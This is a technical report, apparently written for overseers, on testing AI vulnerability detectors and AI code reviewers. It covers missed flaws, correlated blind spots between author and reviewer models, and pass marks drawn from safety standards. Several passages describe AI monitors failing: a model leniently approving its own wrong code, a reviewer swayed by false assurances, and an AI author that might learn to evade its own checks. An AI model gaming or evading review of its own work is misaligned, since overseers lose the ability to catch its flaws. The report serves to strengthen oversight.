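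Some of this gap comes from how Anthropic chose the findings. In May, Mythos had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings, or 27%, as high or critical. The 91.5% figure is much higher largely because Anthropic puts serious findings first. If one assessor's high ratings decide which findings go forward, a second assessor will usually rate them lower on average, even if neither is biased.

The outside firms downgraded many findings too. By May, they and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. So a merge gate that blocks a change whenever the detector reports a "high" flaw would often block it for something minor.

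The greater risk for an overseer is the opposite mistake, where the detector finds a serious flaw but rates it low, and nobody reads the report. These percentages don't show how often that happens. To find out, a company would have to review a sample of the low-rated findings, which Anthropic's process leaves until last.

### What curl's maintainers made of the reports

The curl project allows a closer look at individual findings because its maintainers publish their verdicts. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the first test, in May. Someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives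 that described limitations already mentioned in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

A larger test followed in November, after curl had joined OSS Scanner. Anthropic launched this service in October because Anthropic could not review findings fast enough, so projects receive the reports without any human review. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the verdicts on the 45 reported vulnerabilities in the first batch.

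| Verdict of curl's maintainers | May | November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

In November, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. The 91% is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. The company's high rate and its critics' complaints can both be accurate, because the company counts real bugs and the critics count vulnerabilities.

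Curl's 11% is probably lower than most projects would see. Its code has been tested so heavily that few vulnerabilities are left, and a low base rate lowers precision. Its maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which may partly explain why 80% of this batch were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified things as vulnerabilities much too readily.

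One of the four bad reports recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A maintainer noticed the error, but a company that lets an AI author rewrite whatever the detector flags, with no further check, might have shipped the new flaw.

In May, Stenberg dismissed the excitement over Mythos as mainly marketing, but he also wrote that AI tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. The Mythos report had described about twenty bugs in all, with few false positives. Before that, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more CVEs, in eight to ten months. He warns that projects that don't use such tools give attackers the chance to find the flaws first.

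### Flaws left behind after a clean result

A vulnerability that the detector missed has no entry in any ledger, and it comes to light only if somebody else finds it.

Stenberg posted on 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more in curl's code and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no findings. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes how AISLE, a security company, then ran its own AI system on curl and submitted 29 reports within days. Curl's maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities and issued a CVE for each, all rated low severity.

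Fort works for AISLE, which sells the system, but curl's maintainers decided which findings counted. His "six to zero" summary is less fair, because the maintainers had already fixed what the other tools found in earlier rounds, and AISLE was searching only what those tools had left. AISLE had also scanned curl before May, so it must have missed any of the six flaws that were already there. The result can't show which tool has the higher recall.

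Two of the most capable detectors available had reported nothing further to find, but at least six vulnerabilities remained. Anthropic's own scanner found five more in November, although some may have been in newer code, or a newer model may have found them.

### Three models and 121 findings

Another way to learn about misses is to run several detectors on the same code and see how much their findings overlap. Echo, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, did this with Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the test covered two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. All three models worked on the same version of the code, with the same instructions and tools.

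The three models raised 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, findings in code an attacker could not reach, and behaviour the projects had documented, leaving 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

The three models therefore found an average of 48 of the 121 issues each. A company that used only one of them would, on average, have missed 60% of those issues, plus any that all three missed.

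The models also disagreed about severity. One issue was in a package with more than 350 million downloads a month. GLM-5.3 rated it critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo rated it low after validation. Across all 121 issues, the models rated 45% high or critical, and 26% kept that rating after testing.

Agreement between models was not a reliable sign that a finding was real. According to Echo's press release, carried in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), all three models flagged eight of the original findings, and Echo's filter removed seven of them.

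Echo sells a product that runs several models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that their findings overlap little. The test was also small, and some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since even two runs of the same model can produce different findings.

### Estimating what all three missed

Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey a forest. If most species turn up in only one of several surveys, there are probably many more that no survey has found. Chao2 is a standard formula for estimating how many species were missed. The calculation below applies it to Echo's counts but does not come from Echo.

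Suppose that each model has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given issue, and that one model's success doesn't affect another's.

| Found by | Expected share of all issues | Echo's count |
|---|---|---:|
| No model | (1 − *p*)³ | Unknown |
| One model | 3*p*(1 − *p*)² | 100 |
| Two models | 3*p*²(1 − *p*) | 20 |
| All three | *p*³ | 1 |

Multiplying the first share by the third and dividing by the square of the second gives exactly 1/3, whatever *p* is. The number of issues that no model found is therefore about 100² ÷ (3 × 20), or 167. Chao2 is usually written in a slightly different form, which gives the same answer:

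total = 121 + (2/3) × 100² ÷ (2 × 20) ≈ 288

On this estimate, the three models together found about 42% of the issues, and each model alone found about one in six. At that rate, all three models should have found about 1.3 issues in common, close to the actual count of one.

Some real flaws are harder to find than others. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own implicit rules, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. When difficulty varies, the models tend to find the same easy flaws, and the formula underestimates the total. In that case, 288 is a minimum, and the models found at most 42% of the flaws. Flaws of a kind that none of the models can detect don't affect the counts, so they would be in addition to the estimated total.

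Other errors would make the estimated total too high. Echo's 121 findings are potential issues, and it sent only the 55 rated high or critical to automated testing, which confirmed 31 as high. If half of the 100 findings reported by only one model were wrong, the formula would give a total of about 113 real issues, of which the models found 63%. The total would also be too high if the models differed greatly in ability or specialised in different kinds of flaw. In the extreme case, three models could together find every flaw without any two of them finding the same one.

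Because the counts are small, the estimate would be uncertain even if every assumption held. The usual 95% range would run from about 210 to 420 issues, which would put the share found between 29% and 57%. So "at most 42%" is a rough guide, and it depends on most of the 121 findings being real.

Anthropic's experience seems to conflict with such low overlap. In November the company wrote that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, though it gave no figures for how often this happens. It is shortening the time before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027.

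Both observations could be correct. If any one scan has a one-in-six chance of finding a certain flaw, two scans will rarely both find it. But if ten other people scan the same popular project independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is 84%. This is a problem for a company that relies on a single scan, because attackers may collectively run many more.

### Making the same estimate on private code

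A company can estimate how many vulnerabilities its detectors miss by running two of them on the same version of its code. Suppose its engineers confirm 30 vulnerabilities from the first detector and 20 from the second, with 12 found by both. The second detector found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the vulnerabilities, its 20 would put the total at 50. Together the detectors found 38, so about 12 remain undetected.

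The engineers have to remove false alarms before counting, and they should match findings by the underlying mistake, because two reports about one flaw may name different lines. Neither detector should have access to the other's results. Even then, the company should treat the 12 as a minimum, since two language models may well overlook the same kinds of flaw. If neither ever detects missing permission checks, for example, the estimate will leave those flaws out.

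## Check whether the reviewer is independent of the code's author

A second check helps only with flaws the first missed, so its value depends on how often the two miss the same flaws. A detector that reads AI-written code is a second check, because the model that wrote the code had a chance to avoid each flaw. If the author and the detector overlook the same flaws, the detector will do worse on that author's code than its test scores suggest.

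### How shared misses weaken a second check

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 4%. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the figure is higher. With *m* for each reviewer's miss rate and *r* for the correlation between their misses (0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if they are identical),

share that both miss = *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.16*r*.

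| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, a second reviewer that catches 80% of flaws overall catches only 40% of the flaws the first reviewer missed. A reviewer can likewise be less likely to catch the flaws that the code's author missed.

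Some correlation between two reviewers' misses is almost unavoidable, because some flaws are harder to find than others. If half of all flaws are easy enough that nobody misses them, and each reviewer misses 40% of the rest, each misses 20% overall. Both miss the same 8% of flaws, which is a correlation of 0.25, even if the reviewers have nothing else in common.

### OpenAI's reviewer shares a model with its author

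OpenAI's code reviewer reads every change to the company's internal code. Trębacz and colleagues say it is the same underlying model as the Codex agent that writes code, given a different task. They found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it could read only the change. They also chose to give up some recall for precision.

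Their published figures describe the comments that the reviewer made.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 52.7% of comments lead to a code change | How often authors act on a comment | Flaws that drew no comment |
| Over 80% of reactions to comments are positive | Developers' opinion of the comments they reacted to | Comments without a reaction, and missed flaws |
| 36% of changes written entirely by Codex get a comment | How often the reviewer objects | How many of the other 64% had flaws |
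| Authors act on 46% of comments on those changes, against 53% on human-written ones | Whether comments are as useful on AI-written code | Whether the reviewer misses more in AI-written code |

None of these four figures measures how often the reviewer misses a flaw. If Codex had the same blind spot as author and reviewer, it would not comment on the resulting flaw, and the figures would not get worse.

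OpenAI measured recall in one experiment by counting how many known issues the current reviewer found at different thinking budgets. An earlier review model had raised these issues, and people had confirmed them. The reviewer consistently found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall on Codex-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, although the two sets of issues may also differ in difficulty. The known issues exclude any that the earlier model missed, so true recall is probably lower for both kinds of code.

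Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. Because comments on AI-written and human-written changes get a similar response, they conclude that oversight is "not being meaningfully weakened". That comparison is too indirect to support much confidence. They also report that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix. This is better evidence because it concerns flaws that got past the reviewer, but they give no number, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. In the accompanying talk, Trębacz says that using the same model to write and review code is itself a risk, since the model's code might avoid the reviewer's objections by default.

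### How often AI-written code has flaws

The number of flaws that get through also depends on how many the author writes. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (2026) reports that code from more than 100 models passed its security tests 56% of the time on average, almost the same as a year earlier. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), which covers 11 new models and 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 68%, and six models scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode sells security tools, so it has an interest in high failure rates.

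Code in public projects looks better. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools and found a detectable weakness in 12.1%. The two results aren't necessarily in conflict, because each of Veracode's tasks concerns some category of vulnerability, while many ordinary files do nothing that affects security. The GitHub figure also leaves out any weakness that the researchers' tools couldn't detect.

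Either rate would make a clean result less reassuring. The detector from the earlier example has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, about one in 470 of the changes it clears is vulnerable. This rises to about one in 35 at a base rate of 12.1%, and one in seven at 44%.

A project's existing code also affects how often coding agents write vulnerable code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a security-critical piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly safe and one where it was mostly flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw in 91% of attempts in the mostly safe version and 42% in the mostly flawed version. Across five agents, the average gap was 35 percentage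 points. A general reminder to follow good security practice narrowed the gap for every agent but didn't close it.

When the researchers asked three of the agents to explain their vulnerable code, the agents cited similar, equally flawed code in the project in 77% of their answers. This complicates the advice to let a reviewer read the whole repository. The reviewer needs that context, but it will also see the same bad examples that misled the author. Nobody seems to have tested whether these examples mislead reviewers too.

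### Models reviewing their own code

Models can often recognise a flaw that they have just written, and asking them to check takes little effort. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their vulnerable code for bugs, they identified the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. They had warned about it without being asked in at most 12%. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable, and correctly called 70 of them (79%) vulnerable.

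Neither of those tests counted false alarms on sound code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) included sound code, and its results are much worse. It collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed every implementation, for a total of 21,800 reviews. The reviewers could write and run tests but had no information about who wrote the code. Overall, they were right 53% of the time. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 92% of the correct implementations but also 77% of the wrong ones.

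Several models were more lenient when reviewing their own code. Three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far fewer of their own correct implementations, so they were more lenient towards their own code overall and only slightly worse at distinguishing correct code from incorrect code. A merge gate would still let through more wrong code if one of these models reviewed its own work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

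These were failures to do what a request asked, not security flaws, and they occurred in small Python projects. A missing length check follows a well-known pattern, which may explain why models recognised their own vulnerabilities so much more often. The results probably apply best to flaws that depend on a project's own rules, such as who may read an invoice.

A model's review can also depend on whether it takes place in the conversation that produced the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code patches and other actions, either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had produced them. In one coding test, a working patch outscored a broken one 99% of the time when the model rated them in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it rated its patch in the same response that produced it. In another test, reviewing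 in the same conversation made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch.

Telling the model that it had written the code didn't cause the effect by itself, and giving it more time to reason didn't reliably help. The effect was weak or absent when the code came from somewhere else, so a vendor that tests its reviewer on other people's code won't detect it. Most of these models are now old, but a review should still start in a new session without the author's conversation, since this is easy to do. This removes only part of the problem, because the GPT models in Cuadron and Gupta's test favoured their own code even in a new session.

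### Reviewers from another company

A reviewer's ability can matter more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program, either the original or a corrected one.

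| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after | Wrong programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed no more of the wrong ones than Claude did, and it broke 13 that had worked. Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs, but they were still no better than Claude's own unreviewed programs. A weaker reviewer from another company may do more harm than good if it can rewrite code without a further check.

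*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of second reviews. Song planted 150 errors in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 of the errors (43%), while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (57%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model.

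Song's counts allow a rough estimate of the correlation. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that both missed. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about 54 in common, so the correlation is about 0.3. That is a fairly good result for a mixed pair, but the study is weak evidence because an automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, Song couldn't check the Claude records against the model's original output, and only ten of the 30 texts were code.

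Larger studies of other tasks also find that models from different companies fail together more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman et al., 2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the results by majority vote. Five programs from different models were right 91% of the time when combined, up from 88% for one program. That improvement was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, compared with under 30% for five programs from a single model.

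Some shared mistakes come from the specification rather than the models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 shared failures among 48 programs written by coding agents, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. It traces the faults to a small number of weaknesses in the specification. A reviewer working from the same vague requirements as the author can make the same mistake, whichever company trained the reviewer.

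Using better models may not make the reviewer more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when the models come from different companies. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that stronger models became less effective at checking their own solutions but more effective at checking those of other model families. Both findings can be true if a stronger checker catches enough extra mistakes to make up for the greater overlap in errors.

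The evidence on code review itself is mixed. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 samples, and none found anything in 19 of them. Adding a second model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 added more false alarms and hardly any new bugs. On whole projects, where models also choose what to read, the findings of Echo's three models overlapped far less. A buyer can't assume either result and has to test the pair of models it plans to use.

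### When one tool believes another

Two tools can also start to fail together because one reads the other's output. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this in 16,572 audits, using eleven model set-ups from four vendors and 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul. They built a static analyser that lists the risky operations in a function and notes, for each one, which safety checks apply and what the function fails to guarantee. For `save_name`, a true note would be that nothing limits `len` before the copy.

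They then gave models the same functions with false notes. Some were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the check it was missing. Others were false alarms that a repaired function was missing a check it contained. Each false note replaced a true note about the same operation, so any change in the verdicts came from the note's content.

False assurances made some models miss more vulnerabilities. With true notes, deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions, but with false assurances it detected 64%. In a follow-up test, four of seven models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven models, and sometimes raised it. With false alarms, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions, up from 67%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

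The models could have caught most of the false assurances. In its ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Apparently, the model searches for a check when told it is missing but moves on when told it exists.

Instructions in the prompt were an unreliable fix. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points on the functions the researchers had used to develop the idea, but the gain on new functions was small enough to be chance. It worked better to have the model check each claim against the code in a separate call, then give the audit a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%.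 A second model, qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which could be chance.

Even the 12-point gain may be an overestimate. With true notes, deepseek-chat detected only about 60% of the same functions, so the list of contradicted claims probably did more than undo the damage from the false notes. The list also pointed to the place where the check was missing. Liu and Gao designed the errors so that a reader of the function could disprove them. In real use, an analyser's errors will be rarer and may be harder to refute.

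Many products pass an analyser's results to a language model, so a buyer should ask which kinds of results are passed on. Warnings are fairly safe to pass on. A claim that a pointer has been checked, or that a path can never run, needs to be verified separately first, because an error there makes the model more likely to miss the same flaw the analyser missed. The formula for two independent reviewers no longer applies when one tool receives the other's results, even if the tools have nothing else in common. The simplest safeguard is to run each tool without the other's results and combine the findings afterwards, though this produces more false alarms.

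Liu and Gao also cite several studies in which text around the code swayed a reviewer's verdict, so results on honest mistakes do not carry over to cases where the author means to deceive.

### Measure the overlap on the author's own flaws

A company can test independence by comparing the reviewer's miss rate on two sets of real vulnerabilities, one from code written by the company's coding model and one from code written by people or other models. The sets should contain similar kinds of flaws. The flaws should come from tests, incidents or human review, because a list of flaws the reviewer found would leave out the ones it misses. With 50 flaws in each set, the difference in miss rates has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a difference between miss rates of 20% and 40% would barely be detectable.

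To calculate the correlation between two reviewers' misses, the company needs only to know how many of the flaws each one missed and how many both missed. If each misses 20 out of 100 flaws, including 12 that both miss, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or 0.5. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes.

If the correlation is high, a third language model may add less than a different kind of check. The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment wrote their own tests, but these failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in at most 13% of pairs. By contrast, agents completed 59% of chains of 20 requests, up from 51%, when they received only a "verification failed" message after each failed request and had one chance to repair it. A test written by someone who knows what the code should do, or a sanitizer that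 reports a bad memory write, doesn't depend on the code author's understanding of the task.

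## Set a pass mark and keep testing after deployment

A company should decide what result would make it reject a detector before running the test. Otherwise it can excuse a disappointing score, or keep changing the prompt until the score looks good. Suppose ten detectors each miss 5% of flaws and their misses are unrelated. Each has only about a 5% chance of finding all 59 flaws in a test, but there is a 39% chance that at least one of the ten will. A company that tries many tools or prompts therefore needs to test the one it chooses on a fresh set of flaws.

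### What the acceptance test contains

The company should test the detector in the exact setup it will use, with the same model version, prompt, tools, spending limit and cutoff. The test needs three kinds of material.

| Material | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Whole projects as they stood just before recent, unpublished security fixes | Miss rate |
| The same projects after the fixes | Whether the verdict depends on the flaw |
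| Every change from an ordinary month | False positive rate, and precision at the company's own base rate |

For the ordinary month, engineers have to read only the changes that the detector flags. If a company makes 2,000 changes a month and 1% are vulnerable, a detector with 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate will flag about 26. This part of the test can't measure misses, because nobody knows which of the unflagged changes are vulnerable.

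A flaw should count as found only if someone who has read the fix judges that the report identifies its cause. That person needs enough time to check the report. In her talk, Trębacz describes dismissing some of the OpenAI reviewer's comments on her own code, then discovering after an hour's work that they were right.

The company should also run the detector on each flaw several times, because its results vary. If authors can resubmit code to a merge gate, the company should count a flaw as missed when any run misses it.

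### How many flaws the test needs

If a detector misses a share *m* of all flaws, its chance of finding all of *n* independent flaws is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With *m* at 5% and *n* at 59, that chance is 4.8%. A company whose detector finds all 59 can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 flaws with no misses. As a quick approximation, the miss rate is probably below 3/*n* after *n* flaws with no misses.

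A detector can miss a few flaws and still pass, but the company then has to test it on more flaws. The table shows how many the company needs for 95% confidence.

| To show a miss rate below | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 3 misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 37 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

Suppose a detector misses 3 of 100 flaws. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 7.6%, so it passes a 10% mark but fails a 5% one. Before testing, the company must choose the size of the test and the number of misses it will allow. If it keeps adding flaws to the test until the result looks good, the table no longer applies.

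A good detector can also fail the smallest test. One with a true miss rate of 1% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59 flaws and failing. If the company uses 153 flaws and allows up to three misses, the same detector has a 93% chance of passing.

These figures assume that the flaws are independent. If a developer pasted the same flawed code into 20 files, a detector that misses one copy will probably miss them all, so the company should count them as one flaw. The flaws should also resemble those in the code the detector will check after deployment. A company's records contain only flaws that somebody found, which may be easier to detect than the rest.

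A detector can pass overall and still miss most flaws of one kind. Claude Code found 72% of the flaws in Li and colleagues' whole-project test but missed at least 60% of the use-after-free flaws. If a test of 59 flaws includes only three of that kind and the detector finds all three, its miss rate on that kind could still be as high as 63%. To show a miss rate below 5% for each of eight kinds, the company would need 59 flaws of each, or 472 in total. Few companies have that many, so most should concentrate on the kinds that would do them the most harm.

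Sound changes are easier to collect. A company can show that the false positive rate is below 0.5% by testing 598 sound changes with no false alarms, or about 1,550 with three false alarms.

### How safety standards decide when a tool may replace a check

Engineers who build cars, aircraft and chemical plants have long had to decide when to trust a tool or a safeguard. Their standards contain useful rules for when one check may replace another, though they don't specifically cover AI vulnerability detectors.

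Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers first rate the impact a tool could have if it is wrong, according to Siemens' summary. They rate it TI1 if they can argue that the tool could neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. They then rate their confidence that something will prevent or detect the tool's malfunctions, as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or anything less (TD3). The two ratings together give a tool confidence level.

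| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need formal qualification, but tools at TCL1 do not. A vulnerability detector is TI2 because it can miss a flaw. If it wrongly clears `save_name` but a later test always runs the program with long names under a sanitizer, the company can argue that this error should be rated TD1. If nothing else checks the code, the rating is TD3.

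Adding checks around a tool can be cheaper than proving that the tool is reliable. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed a real set of 37 tools for developing car software. At first, 11 needed qualification, but only one did after the team added simple checks, such as having someone inspect a log file. They also warn that a duplicate tool may share a component with the original and so fail in the same way.

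Aviation rules focus more closely on which other checks the tool will replace. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the committee behind DO-330 wanted assurance that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. The required level of qualification depends on how critical the software is, from A (most critical) to D, and on three criteria from a related standard, DO-178C. LDRA, which makes testing tools, sets them out as follows, with TQL-1 as the strictest level.

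| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and its use justifies dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error, but the other checks stay | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The level a detector needs therefore depends on its job. If it takes over one check and people still do the others, TQL-5 is enough, and the user can qualify the tool without any information from its maker. If a company uses the detector's results to justify dropping other checks on critical software, the detector needs TQL-4, which requires detailed requirements for everything the tool does and evidence that it meets them.

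Pothon describes how to move from one to the other. A company first qualifies the tool at TQL-5 and keeps the other checks. If some of those checks never detect an error, the company can use that record to argue for dropping them. An overseer could introduce a detector in the same way, keeping human review until there is good evidence that reviewers no longer find anything the detector missed.

The third standard, IEC 61511, covers plants that handle dangerous materials. Engineers count independent protection layers, which are safeguards that can each stop an accident even if the others fail. Primatech lists seven attributes that the Center for Chemical Process Safety proposed for these layers: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Under the default checklist in GE Vernova's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a safeguard must meet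 every criterion, and whatever starts the accident must not also disable it. That last condition would be hard to meet for a model that reviews its own code.

Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. A detector's miss rate is one such probability, because every vulnerable change is a demand on it. A table for preliminary calculations from AIChE, the chemical engineers' institute, lists the failure probability as 1 in 10 for an ordinary control system and 1 in 100 for a relief valve. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, explains that IEC 61511 lets engineers credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and limits how many times they can claim that credit in one accident scenario. By analogy, a company shouldn't count five runs of the same model as five layers.

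Two different layers also deserve less credit if they tend to fail together, like reviewers who tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends using different kinds of technology to prevent such shared failures.

### Where a language model fits these standards badly

DO-330 allows a company to reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the version, requirements and operating environment are unchanged. If the tool or its environment changes, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for an analysis of the change's impact, followed by new verification or qualification. A vendor that hosts a language model may replace it several times a year, and even a new prompt can change which flaws the model reports.

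Another problem is that a language model might find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next, even when the code hasn't changed. A conventional analyser normally gives the same result for the same code, so if it passes a test once, it should pass it again. Nobody can write complete requirements for a language model's behaviour either, which makes any level stricter than TQL-5 hard to reach.

Wagner and Cofer studied a possible way round this for NASA, which is to have a complex tool produce a proof of its claim, then qualify a separate proof checker instead of the tool. This already works for many reports of flaws, because a company can rerun the crashing input without trusting the model that wrote it. It doesn't help with an ordinary report of no flaws, because that comes with nothing to check.

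The largest difference from a chemical plant is that an attacker, or an AI author trained against the detector, may search for the detector's weaknesses. A pass mark based on unintentional mistakes gives no assurance against either.

### Pass marks for the four jobs

None of these standards sets a miss rate for a vulnerability detector. The pass marks below are suggestions based on the arithmetic above and how serious errors are in each job, and no standards body or laboratory has endorsed them. The last column gives the closest published threshold.

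| Job | Suggested pass mark | Small test that could show it | Nearest published bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search aid | More than a quarter of the reports the expert reads are right | 9 right out of 20 | None specific to experts |
| Second reader | Person and detector together miss about half as many flaws as the person alone | 100 flaws with the detector and 100 without | Google: at most 10% of review comments lead to no action. Trębacz and colleagues: a comment's expected benefit exceeds its cost |
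| Merge gate | Miss rate below 10%, and false positive rate below 0.5% per change | 29 flaws with no misses, and 598 sound changes with no false alarms | Ding and colleagues: false positive rate of 0.5% per function. Kenexis: tenfold cap for a control system |
| Only reader | Miss rate below 1% for serious flaws, and below 5% for each important kind | 299 serious flaws with no misses, and 59 of each kind | AIChE: a relief valve fails 1 time in 100 |

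If one in four of a search aid's reports is correct, an expert who spends 25 minutes on each report finds a real flaw about every 100 minutes. That is a good use of time for someone who might otherwise search for days.

When a detector serves as a second reader, the pass mark applies to the person and the detector together, because a detector can score high and still add nothing to what the person finds. If a person alone misses 40% of flaws and the pair misses 20%, a test with 100 flaws reviewed by the person alone and 100 by the pair would measure that 20-point improvement to within about 12 percentage points either way. Each reviewer should see a given flaw only once.

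A merge gate deserves no more trust than an ordinary control system, so it shouldn't be the last check on important code. It should also block a change if the scan crashes or the detector can't process enough code to produce a result.

The mark for an only reader is much stricter because nothing else will catch its misses. A company can adjust it by working out how many flaws would get through:

flaws missed per year = changes per year × base rate × miss rate

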